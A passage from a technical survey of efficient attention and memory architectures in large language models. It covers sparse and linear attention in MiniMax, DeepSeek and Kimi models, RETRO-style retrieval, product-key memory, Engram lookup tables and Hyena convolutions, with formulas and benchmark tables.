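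Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025). While MiniMax was developing MiniMax-01, the mixed design looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, and experiments with small mixed models confirmed this. At a larger scale, the mixed design was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information in sequence. MiniMax built a test for this weakness and improved the design until the gap on that test seemed to close. But Sun did not know whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether there were other hidden weaknesses.

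The other main reason was software. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding errors than full attention, and MiniMax had run into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning of an earlier model, M1. Linear attention also lacked good support for prefix caching, which saves the processed beginning of a conversation for reuse. Full attention stores a separate entry for each token, so a program can reuse any shared beginning. Linear attention blends all the tokens into one state, so a program can reuse a shared beginning only if it saved a copy of the state at exactly the point where that beginning ends. Sun expected engineers to solve these problems, and thought linear attention should in theory need less computation than full attention at a few thousand tokens.

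MiniMax has not published figures for the loss in multi-hop reasoning, so the only support for that claim is the company's own statement. It did publish figures for sliding windows, another alternative it tested for M2, in which some layers attend only to recent tokens. The table shows scores after pretraining. RULER tests retrieval from long texts, and the translation test requires the model to learn from material in its prompt.

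| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER multiple queries, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |

The harm from the windows is not visible in the first three rows. After fine-tuning, the version with windows also scored lower on repairing software (50.2 against 54.7) and much lower on one customer-service test (21.0 against 32.5), though it scored higher on another (67.5 against 62.3).

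MiniMax added windows to a model that had already learned with full attention, so these tests do not show that windows fail in general. Sun explains that the heads that find distant information form early in pretraining, and that later training can hardly change them. A model that trains with windows from the start might distribute this work differently. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss also mixes windows with full attention, which surprised the MiniMax team.

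### A learned index

By the time MiniMax released M2, DeepSeek had already put a different kind of sparse attention into a large model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, selects tokens by their content. In each layer, a small extra network called the indexer gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j)·ReLU(q(t, j)·k(s))

Here the q(t, j) are small query vectors, k(s) is a small key, w(t, j) is the weight of indexer head j, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies ordinary softmax attention only to those.

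Choosing tokens is an all-or-nothing step, so gradient descent cannot train the indexer through the model's predictions. The neural Turing machine avoided this problem by spreading every access over the whole memory. DeepSeek instead trains the indexer to imitate the main attention, by penalising differences between its scores and the main attention weights. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes two stages of training, starting from a finished model with full attention. The first stage trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, and the second trained the whole model to work with the selected tokens, on 943.7 billion.

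The sparse model performed about as well as its predecessor on standard benchmarks and in blind comparisons by users. It scored four points higher on an outside test of reasoning over long texts. This conversion succeeded where MiniMax's sliding windows had failed, probably because the indexer can still select any earlier token, so the attention heads that look up distant information still work.

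MiniMax adopted a similar method in M3, which came out in June 2026. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, a group that includes Sun, select blocks of 128 consecutive tokens instead of single tokens. The score of block b for token i is the highest score of any token in it:

M(i, b) = max over j in b of q(i)·k(j)/√d

Each group of attention heads reads the 16 best blocks, or 2,048 tokens in total. One of these blocks always contains the current token. Consecutive tokens lie next to each other in memory, so a GPU can load a whole block at once and process it as a dense matrix. Reformer and Sparse Access Memory had to collect scattered entries, which GPUs do slowly.

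Lai and colleagues tested the method in a 109-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on three trillion tokens. It matched a full-attention model of the same size on benchmarks. At a million tokens, it processed input 14.2 times as fast as the full-attention model and generated output 7.6 times as fast. It was also more than a thousand times the size of the largest Performer in the original paper, which had about 75 million parameters.

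At a million tokens, attention took 28.4 times fewer operations per token than full attention. Reading the 2,048 selected tokens takes only about 1/256 of the operations of full attention. The index, which still scores every earlier token, takes about another 1/32, or roughly eight ninths of the remaining operations. Its computation grows with the square of the text's length, as full attention's does, so the total saving could never exceed about 32 times.

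MiniMax says M3 has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and a context window of a million tokens. According to FlagOS, M3 scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, which was higher than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.7. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other releases with sparse attention, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and a LongCat model.

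### A state that can overwrite itself

Linear attention returned in another form. The original linear transformer adds every key and value to a running sum and cannot remove any of them. Suppose a program sets x to 5 and later to 8, and the layer stores both values under the same key. When a later token looks up x, the layer returns the average, 6.5, instead of 8.

The delta rule, which Titans also builds on, replaces the old value instead. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combines it with gradual forgetting. In the notation used for the linear transformer, with k scaled to length one, the state S changes in two steps:

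S ← Diag(α)·S

S ← S + β·k(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

The first step multiplies each row of the state by its own factor in α, between 0 and 1. The second step moves Sᵀk, the value currently stored under the key k, towards the new value v. A lookup of x now returns 8 if β = 1 and there is no forgetting, while at β = 0 the layer writes nothing for the new token. The layer computes α and β from the current token, so it can learn what to overwrite and what to keep.

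Delta-rule layers can be trained in parallel, even though each update depends on what the state already contains. As in the linear transformer, the keys, values and factors do not depend on what the layer has just read, so each update multiplies the state by a known matrix and adds another known matrix. A program can therefore combine many updates before applying them to the state, which avoids the slow step-by-step training of a neural Turing machine. Yang and colleagues published a parallel training method based on this in 2024.

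In Kimi K3, the state stays at one 128-by-128 matrix per head, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. A full-attention head with keys and values of 128 numbers each would use as much memory after 64 tokens. The small state also limits exact recall, as it did in the linear transformer, so Moonshot uses full attention in every fourth layer. Only those layers store an entry for every token, which explains why the earlier test model Kimi Linear needed up to 75% less memory. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi Linear also generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

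*Kimi Linear* appeared in October 2025, the same month MiniMax gave up linear attention. It reported that the mixed design matched or outperformed full attention on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning when both models had the same size and training. Kimi Linear's better update rule may explain why the two companies reached different conclusions. MiniMax's Lightning Attention has no step that removes the value stored under a particular key, and multi-hop reasoning depends on retrieving the right value each time. But nobody has published a direct comparison of the two methods at very large scale. Kimi Linear was also a much smaller model than K3, and MiniMax had warned of a loss in performance that appears only at scale.

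### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and handles texts of up to a million tokens. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the number of active parameters as 104 billion. Moonshot's launch post calls K3 the first open model of its size and places it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but ahead of the other models tested. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model exploits software vulnerabilities. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the best earlier open-weight model had scored 24%, and the leading closed models were well ahead of K3.

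K3 shows that delta-rule layers can work in one of the best models of its time, but how much they contribute is less clear. Moonshot estimates that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as the previous model, K2, but this figure combines the effect of the delta-rule layers with those of a new kind of residual connection, sparser experts, and better data and training methods.

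K3 was probably not trained with frontier-level compute. It has 104 billion active parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb it would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 is thought to have used five times that much compute.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 552 billion parameters, plus 196 billion in Engram's lookup tables. The model trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. It uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it generates. Its pretraining compute was therefore about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4.

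V3.2 was trained with full attention before it switched to sparse attention. V4.1-Flash used sparse attention from the start of pretraining, on sequences of 64,000 tokens. Almost every layer combines a sliding window over recent tokens with a selection from the whole text, and some layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. In the upper half of the network, one layer scores the whole text and picks 16,384 candidate positions, and later layers select only from those. As a result, generating a token after a million others takes only a quarter more computation than after 4,000.

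The model also stores 890 bytes per token in GPU memory for the whole-text part of its attention, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model would have needed 437 times as much, or about 400 gigabytes.

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches closed frontier models on standard tests of AI agents and reasons about as well as K3, but still trails the largest models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2026) states that the model outperforms the company's larger flagship, V4-Pro. The company redirected V4-Pro's users to the new model within days, so it presumably trusts this sparse model's performance beyond the benchmarks.

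### What had changed since 2020

The most important change was the increase in context length. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at a time, while K3 can process up to a million, about 500 times as many. AI agents need such lengths to work through large collections of code or documents, and at those lengths full attention in every layer takes most of the computation. The saving from sparse or linear attention therefore grew from less than one percent to enough to justify a difficult change.

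Developers also wrote the missing software. Lai and colleagues designed their GPU programs together with the attention method, and Moonshot published GPU programs for KDA. Prefix caching was one of the gaps Sun had identified, and third-party notes on *Kimi K3* list a version for KDA among the new components. According to Kimi, an early version of K3 did most of the team's optimisation of GPU programs late in the model's development. If AI routinely does this work, unusual operations will be at less of a disadvantage than capsule routing was in 2019.

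The designs had also become more conservative. Linformer, Performer and the linear transformer were designed to avoid comparing each token with all the earlier ones, but the models that reached very large scale still make that comparison somewhere. In K3, every fourth layer makes it in full. In M3 and the DeepSeek models, a small index makes it with little computation, and ordinary softmax attention then processes the best matches. At long lengths, their computation still grows with the square of the length, but with a much smaller constant.

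### Old designs or new ones?

The table shows the time from an early paper on each idea to a very large model that used it. Only the GPT-3 figure is strictly a lag to frontier training, because the other models were probably not trained at the frontier.

| Idea | Early paper | Very large model | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sparse patterns | Sparse Transformer, April 2019 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 1.1 |
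| Linear attention | Linear transformer, June 2020 | MiniMax-01, January 2025 | 4.6 |
| Selecting tokens by content | Routing Transformer, March 2020 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | 5.5 |
| Delta rule with parallel training | Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | about 2 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Kimi Linear, October 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 0.8 |

The Routing Transformer, described in *Efficient Content-Based Sparse Attention with Routing Transformers* (2020), chose which tokens to compare by the similarity of their content and set new records on several long-sequence benchmarks. It had the same aim as DeepSeek's indexer but was designed to avoid scoring every pair of tokens. The indexer does score every pair, using a formula that takes less computation than full attention, and it learns by imitating full attention. It therefore seems better described as a new design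 for an old problem. If so, its adoption was not delayed, because DeepSeek introduced it in the large model that used it.

KDA is closer to its ancestor, the linear transformer. It still multiplies a query by a fixed-size state built from keys and values, which was the linear transformer's main novelty. But KDA updates that state differently, and K3 also uses full-attention layers, so the linear transformer reached very large scale in altered form. K3's linear layers reached that scale six years after the 2020 linear transformer and nine months after the paper that introduced KDA.

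## 2019 to 2026: Retrieval from text databases and learned tables

Full and efficient attention both work on the text a model is currently processing. Anything else the model can recall, such as who wrote a particular novel, comes from its parameters. A standard transformer uses every parameter for every token, so storing more facts takes more computation. Since 2019, researchers have tried to avoid this increase by adding a very large store and using only a small fraction of it for each token. In some designs the store is a text database, and in others it is a table of vectors trained with the rest of the model.

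*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) described RETRO, the Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, which is the best-known design with a text database. Retrieval later became widespread in a simpler form that needs no special architecture. A very large training run used learned tables in September 2026.

### kNN-LM and REALM

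kNN-LM, one of RETRO's forerunners, adds a database to a finished language model. A program runs the model over a large body of text and stores, for every token, the model's internal vector at that point and the token that came next. When the model later has to predict a token, the program finds the stored vectors nearest to the current one and checks which tokens followed them, giving more weight to closer matches. It then mixes the two predictions:

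p(token) = λ·p_neighbours(token) + (1 − λ)·p_model(token)

Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 10%, and all the neighbours point to that token. With λ = 0.118, the value Borgeaud and colleagues chose for their version of kNN-LM, the probability rises to 0.118 + 0.882 × 0.1, or about 21%.

This works with any language model and needs no retraining. But the network never processes the retrieved text, so it cannot reason about it. Storing a vector for every token also takes a lot of space. Borgeaud and colleagues needed 15 terabytes for Wikipedia's four billion tokens. At that rate, the 1.8 trillion tokens in their largest database would have taken about 6,700 terabytes.

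REALM, another forerunner, places retrieved documents in front of the model's input and trains the search component together with the language model. Because the search component keeps changing, the training program must periodically recompute the vectors for the whole database, which limits the database's size. Both kNN-LM and REALM worked with a few billion tokens at most.

### How RETRO finds and reads text

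RETRO splits both the database and the input into chunks of 64 tokens. It runs each database chunk through the language model BERT and averages the output vectors to get the chunk's key. Storing one key per chunk instead of one per token reduced the space needed for Wikipedia from 15 terabytes to 215 gigabytes. BERT's parameters stay frozen, so the keys remain valid throughout training.

An input of 2,048 tokens contains 32 chunks. For each chunk, the program computes the BERT vector and finds the database chunks with the closest keys. It retrieves each of these neighbours and the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document. If the input matches the start of a known passage, those 64 tokens often contain what comes next. A search through two trillion tokens takes about 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough to generate text but too slow for training. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore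 found the neighbours of all training chunks in advance, and excluded any neighbour from the same document as the chunk.

A small two-layer transformer then encodes the retrieved text. The main model applies chunked cross-attention to the result in every third layer from the sixth onwards. This works like ordinary attention, except that the queries come from the input and the keys and values come from the encoded neighbours. With two neighbours of 128 tokens each, including their continuations, every input token attends to 256 retrieved tokens. The computation grows in proportion to the amount of retrieved text.

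When the model predicts the sixth chunk, it reads the neighbours of the fifth. It cannot use the sixth chunk's own neighbours, because finding them requires the tokens it is trying to predict. Information from earlier neighbours still reaches later chunks through the ordinary attention layers.

Borgeaud and colleagues gave an example that starts with two sentences about beavers building near rivers. With retrieval turned off, the model soon moved on to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos. With retrieval on, it found passages about lodges and dams and kept writing about beavers.

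### RETRO's results

Borgeaud and colleagues trained four RETRO models, with 172 million to 7.5 billion parameters, and a baseline transformer without retrieval for each. The retrieval components added 30% more parameters to the smallest model but only 8% to the largest. RETRO predicted text better than its baseline at every size, and the advantage did not shrink as the models grew. The improvement was roughly the same as from a tenfold increase in parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO answered 45.5% correctly after fine-tuning, compared with 30.4% for its baseline. REALM had reached 40.4%, and the best earlier system 54.7%.

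RETRO's most widely known result is that it performed comparably to GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of texts, with 25 times fewer parameters. Borgeaud and colleagues made this comparison indirectly, testing RETRO against Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) because both had already outperformed GPT-3 on almost all parts of the Pile. RETRO did better than both on most parts. It did no better than its own baseline on mathematics problems and technical chat logs, probably because the database contained little useful text for them.

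RETRO's parameter count also excludes its database, which took up 93 terabytes. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so RETRO needed more than 200 times as much storage, though it used far less computation per token.

A larger database gave much better results in a test on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 collection. MassiveText is DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code.

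| Design | Database | Tokens in database | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | – | 22.96 |
| kNN-LM | Wikipedia | 4 billion | 19.54 |
| RETRO | Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| RETRO | 1% of MassiveText | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| RETRO | 10% of MassiveText | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| RETRO | all of MassiveText | 1,792 billion | 3.92 |

A perplexity of 3.92 is implausibly good for a small model on unfamiliar text. Borgeaud and colleagues had removed the test articles from the database's copy of Wikipedia, but the database still contained parts of them from other websites, which RETRO could copy.

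### Copying or generalising?

Borgeaud and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gain came from copying. For each test chunk, they found the ten most similar passages in the training data and measured the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of them. They then rescored the models on only the chunks with little overlap. RETRO exploited overlap more than the baseline did, but it still scored better on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with those passages. It also did better on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the database was complete. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that copying explained only a modest part of the gain.

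In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues instead found that most of the gain in their own RETRO model came from tokens that appeared in both the retrieved text and the test text, and that even limited overlap could lower the loss considerably.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 10%, for a perplexity of 10. Retrieval then raises the probability to 90% for one token in ten, because that token also appears in a neighbour, and changes nothing for the other nine. The perplexity falls by a fifth, to 8.0. If the copied tokens were scattered names and numbers, no chunk would share a run of eight tokens with its neighbours. A test based on long shared runs would not detect this kind of copying, so both sets of findings can be right.

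Copying a name or a date from a reliable source is useful, and is much of the reason for having a database, but it weakens the comparison with GPT-3. If a model predicts a tenth of its tokens better because it can look them up, that does not make it as good at everything else, such as reasoning, as a model ten times its size.

### Retrieval at 48 billion parameters

Researchers at NVIDIA built larger versions of RETRO. The first, Retro++, had 9.5 billion parameters. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) then built one with 48 billion, which they described in *InstructRetro* as the largest language model pretrained with retrieval.

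The NVIDIA team built the model from an ordinary 43-billion-parameter transformer already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They added RETRO's encoder and cross-attention, then continued training on another 100 billion tokens, with a database of 19 billion chunks. Borgeaud and colleagues had tried a similar conversion but kept the original parameters frozen. The NVIDIA team let all parameters change, which gave better perplexity. As a control, they also continued training the ordinary model on the same 100 billion tokens without retrieval.

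The retrieval model had a clearly lower perplexity than the control, and the gap did not shrink between 8 and 48 billion parameters. Retrieval added only 2.58% to the total GPU hours for training. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the retrieval model scored on average 7% higher than the control on short questions and reading comprehension, 10% higher on questions that need longer answers, and 16% higher on summaries. The control also received retrieved passages in its prompt, so these gains were in addition to any from ordinary prompt retrieval.

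Wang and colleagues then removed the encoder, and the ordinary 43-billion-parameter transformer that remained performed about as well as the full model. This was probably because they had switched off the cross-attention during fine-tuning, and pretraining with retrieved text had already taught the main network to use evidence better. Retrieval was therefore valuable mainly as a training method, and the new architecture was unnecessary afterwards. A developer could train a model this way and release one that looks like any other transformer.

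Training took about 3×10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, roughly as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. Only the last twelfth of training used retrieval. As of December 2026, RETRO has no documented use in a frontier run or any other very large run.

Search time may have been an obstacle at larger scale. In the NVIDIA system, finding neighbours took about 4 milliseconds per chunk on a machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, searching for 100 billion tokens would take one machine 72 days. For the 45 trillion tokens that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on, it would take one machine about 90 years, or a thousand machines about a month, even if the search did not slow down in a larger database. A leading developer could afford this, but would want to be sure of the benefit.

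### Why retrieval moved into the prompt

Most systems with retrieval now use a method closer to REALM's. A program searches for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, and an unmodified language model processes them with its ordinary attention layers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The main advantage of putting retrieved text in the prompt is that the model doesn't need retraining. Adding RETRO's components to a trained transformer required access to the model's parameters and, even in the version that needed the least training, 3% of the original training data. Companies that use a closed model through an online service can't access its parameters, but they can put any text in the prompt. They can also switch to a better model as soon as one comes out and keep the rest of the system.

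Prompt retrieval also makes it easier to change the source of information. Borgeaud and colleagues pointed out that the owner of a RETRO model can update its knowledge, or remove private or offensive material, by editing the database. Prompt retrieval allows the same changes but doesn't require the text to be in 64-token chunks with BERT keys, so it can come from a web search, a company's documents or a spreadsheet.

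A model can also use search as a tool: it can decide whether it needs more information, write a query, read the results and try again with different words. By contrast, RETRO searches after every 64 tokens whether or not it needs more information, and its query is always the text it has just processed. BlenderBot 2.0, an early dialogue system, had learned to write internet search queries by 2021, but its developers had to collect conversations in which people wrote such queries.

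RETRO's one clear advantage in 2021 was that it retrieved about 8,000 tokens of text for an input of 2,048 tokens, far more than would have fitted in the prompt of a model like GPT-3. Prompts of up to a million tokens have removed this advantage. Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory Grafting* that retrieval and longer inputs add computation and delay every time someone uses the model. But the sparse and linear attention in recent very large models reduces both for long prompts.

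These advantages are practical and do not show that prompt retrieval gives better answers than RETRO's cross-attention. NVIDIA's comparison, the best available, favoured the model pretrained with retrieval. But most of that benefit remained in an ordinary transformer, which left little reason to adopt RETRO's architecture.

### Product-key memory and Meta's memory layers

Product-key memory, introduced in 2019, replaces a transformer's feed-forward network with a trained table of keys and values, so it needs no text database or separate search system. For each token, the layer computes a query, finds the few keys that match it best and returns a weighted average of their values. Sparse Access Memory also used only a few slots at a time but needed an approximate index to find them. Product-key memory builds each key from two halves, which lets it find the best matches exactly.

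Suppose the table has a million keys. Instead of storing them all, the layer stores two lists of 1,000 half-keys, c and c′, and combines each item in the first list with each item in the second. It also splits the query q into two halves, q₁ and q₂. The score of the key made from half-keys i and j is then a simple sum:

q·k(i, j) = q₁·c(i) + q₂·c′(j)

To find the 32 best keys, the layer takes the 32 best half-keys from each list and checks their 1,024 combinations. No other key can be among the best 32, because replacing a half-key outside its list's top 32 with any of those 32 gives a key that scores at least as high. The layer scores 2,000 half-keys instead of a million full-length keys.

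Meta's 2024 memory layers belong to the same family as product-key memory. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that these designs add a lot of capacity with a negligible increase in computation. Neither product-key memory nor Meta's memory layers have a documented use in a frontier run.

Such tables are still a problem for the hardware. The query depends on the output of the layer below, so the program cannot determine which rows it needs until that layer has run. Either the table has to sit in the GPU's own memory, which is scarce, or the GPU has to wait while the rows arrive from elsewhere.

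### Engram: looking up the last few words

Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University avoided this wait in Engram (January 2026), which chooses its rows from the input tokens alone. A program can therefore fetch the rows before the layer runs. The idea comes from n-gram models, an old kind of language model that predicts the next word from the last few words. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens.

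Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space, which shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. At each position, it then uses the last two tokens as one key and the last three as another. A table with a row for every possible key would be far too large, since 99,000 merged tokens can form almost ten billion pairs and about a million billion triples. Engram instead uses hashing, a fixed calculation that turns each key into a row number. Many keys share a row, so Engram looks up each pair in eight tables and each triple in eight others, each table with its own hash and a different prime number of rows.

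Suppose a simplified hash gives "Milky Way" the number 38 and "of the" the number 43, and the row is the remainder when that number is divided by the number of rows in the table. In a table with five rows, both phrases get row 3, so they collide. In a table with seven rows, "Milky Way" gets row 3 and "of the" gets row 1. Two phrases that collide in one table will almost never collide in all eight.

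Engram joins the retrieved rows into one vector e and computes a key k and a value v from it with trained matrices. A gate then decides how much of the value to use:

α = logistic(h·k/√d)

h ← h + α·v

Here h is the model's internal vector for the current token, d is its length, and both h and k are rescaled before the multiplication. The original design also passes the result through a short convolution. Because h contains information from the rest of the text, the gate can suppress a row that does not fit the context or that came from a collision. In practice, the gate opens at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

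Fetching rows early lets a computer keep the table in its main memory, which is much larger and cheaper than a GPU's. When Cheng and colleagues attached a table with 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion, the model generated text only 2.8% more slowly.

### How the stores differ

The designs differ in what they store, in how the model finds an entry and in when the contents can change.

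| Design | Contents | How the model finds an entry | When the contents change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETRO | Text | Similarity to the previous chunk | When someone edits the database |
| Product-key memory | Trained vectors | Match with an internal vector | During training |
| Engram | Trained vectors | The last few tokens | During training |
| Neural Turing machine | Vectors written by the network | Content or position | While the model runs |

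The owner of a RETRO database can read, correct or delete an entry. An Engram row is a list of numbers that several n-grams share, so nobody can add a document to the table or easily remove one. RETRO can also retrieve a passage that uses different words from the input, while Engram responds only to an exact sequence of tokens.

Zhoubian and colleagues classify Engram as offline memory, which only training can update, and name rigidity and a limited ability to adapt as its main risks. A model with Engram still needs attention or a writable memory to remember something from the current conversation. But Engram avoids the step-by-step updates that made neural Turing machines slow to train.

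### Engram against a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts also has many parameters that stay inactive for any one token, so the parameters given to Engram could instead go to additional experts. Cheng and colleagues kept the total and active parameters fixed and varied how they divided the inactive parameters between experts and Engram. Models did best with 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters in Engram. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109. With most of the inactive parameters in Engram, the model did about as well as with experts alone, and moving even more into Engram made it worse.

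They then trained two larger models on the same 262 billion tokens, each with 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active. MoE-27B had 72 experts to choose from in each layer. Engram-27B had 55 and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for its tables. A third model, Engram-40B, had the same experts as Engram-27B but larger tables.

| Test | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
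| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Facts about rare subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

Engram-27B improved more on reasoning than on trivia, which is surprising for a lookup table. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the table frees layers for harder problems. An ordinary transformer uses about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one particular person, whereas Engram can use the table for such phrases. They found that the internal vectors in layer 5 of Engram-27B were most similar to those in about layer 12 of MoE-27B, as the explanation predicts, though similar vectors do not prove that the layers do the same work.

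Engram also helped with long texts, presumably because attention had fewer nearby words to combine. After additional training on texts of 32,000 tokens, Engram-27B found 97.0% of the facts in a test with several queries at once, compared with 84.2% for MoE-27B. The result was the same for an earlier version of Engram-27B with the same pretraining loss as MoE-27B, so the advantage did not come only from a better model overall.

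*Memory Grafting*, a paper from Tsinghua University and Microsoft, reports smaller benefits from Engram. A model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 52.4% on nine tests with Engram and 52.0% with experts alone. At 0.92 billion parameters, the Engram model averaged 45.0% and the baseline 45.6%. That deficit comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the Engram model scored 47.0%, worse than guessing. On the other eight tests, it averaged 44.8% and the baseline 44.3%. Engram therefore seems to help a little at this size too, but the differences are small enough for one erratic test to reverse them.

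### Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek built Engram into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash eight months after publishing it. The model has 48 tables with about 16 million rows each, for sequences of two, three and four tokens. Their 196 billion parameters make up roughly a quarter of the model's total, close to the share that worked best in the small experiments. DeepSeek kept the gated lookup but made two other changes, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. It dropped the short convolution, which helped too little to justify the added complexity, and trained the tables with a method that needs less memory than Adam, the standard optimizer.

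This was a very large run but not a frontier run. It came well under a year after Engram's publication and seven years after product-key memory. The shorter figure seems more appropriate because Engram finds its rows in a completely different way from product-key memory. DeepSeek had an advantage over outside researchers because it could test its own design and put it straight into its next model.

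In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the finished model depends on its tables by setting every entry to zero. They did the same with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose n-gram tables have about 51 billion parameters.

| Test | DeepSeek, intact | DeepSeek, tables zeroed | Qwen, intact | Qwen, tables zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
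| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Chinese general knowledge (CMMLU) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 36.8 points on PopQA, more than two thirds of its score. Its answers were still well formed but factually wrong. The tables seem to matter most for obscure subjects. For the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one of the gates was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number, the model named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. Across PopQA, this compression lowered the score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points on the most popular quarter.

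These results show where the model stores its facts, but not whether it stores more of them than it would have without Engram, because a model trained without the tables would have stored many of the same facts in its experts. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in a trained Engram model, it kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score, yet Engram-27B had scored just 1.9 points higher on that test than MoE-27B. A fair test at the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need a second model with 196 billion more parameters in experts and none in tables, and DeepSeek has not published one.

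### Tables that a model ignored

Some models trained with such tables barely use them. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models, Logos and Praxis, that trained with Engram-style tables of 1.8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. After training, the gates were almost closed, with average values of at most 0.014, and the tables changed the internal vectors by less than 1%. The developers removed the tables before release, which reduced Logos from 24.4 to 20.8 gigabytes with almost no loss.

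They suggest that the tables were redundant. The first two layers in both models are Mamba-2 blocks, a recurrent design with a short convolution that combines each token with the three before it, so the network had already processed the same short sequences before it reached the first table. This would explain why the tables did not help to recognise phrases, but a convolution with a few weights cannot store millions of facts about rare subjects. The models' small size may also have contributed. Logos has about 10 billion parameters without its tables, and Engram's benefit was small and uneven in the Tsinghua and Microsoft experiments with even smaller models.

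## 2023 to 2026: Hyena and long convolutions

Hyena, published in February 2023, uses convolutions with filters as long as the whole text, unlike the short convolutions in the Metis models. It has no attention layers.

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid comparing every pair of tokens while keeping three properties that they thought made attention work well: any token can affect any later one, the number of parameters does not grow with the length of the text, and the calculation depends on what the text contains.

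### How Hyena replaces attention

A convolution gives each token t a weighted sum of the inputs u up to that point:

(h ∗ u)(t) = Σₛ h(t − s)·u(s)

The weight h depends only on the distance between the two tokens. In an ordinary convolutional network, every value of the filter h is a separate parameter, so a filter that covers 100,000 tokens would need 100,000 parameters for each channel (each of the numbers in a token's vector). Hyena calculates the values with a small feed-forward network (FFN) instead:

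h(t) = Window(t)·FFN(PositionalEncoding(t))

The network takes an encoding of the distance t and outputs the filter's value at that distance. In Poli and colleagues' language models, the network had four layers and a width of 64, however long the text was. The window shrinks the values with distance, at a different rate in each channel, so some channels cover mainly recent text and others reach much further back.

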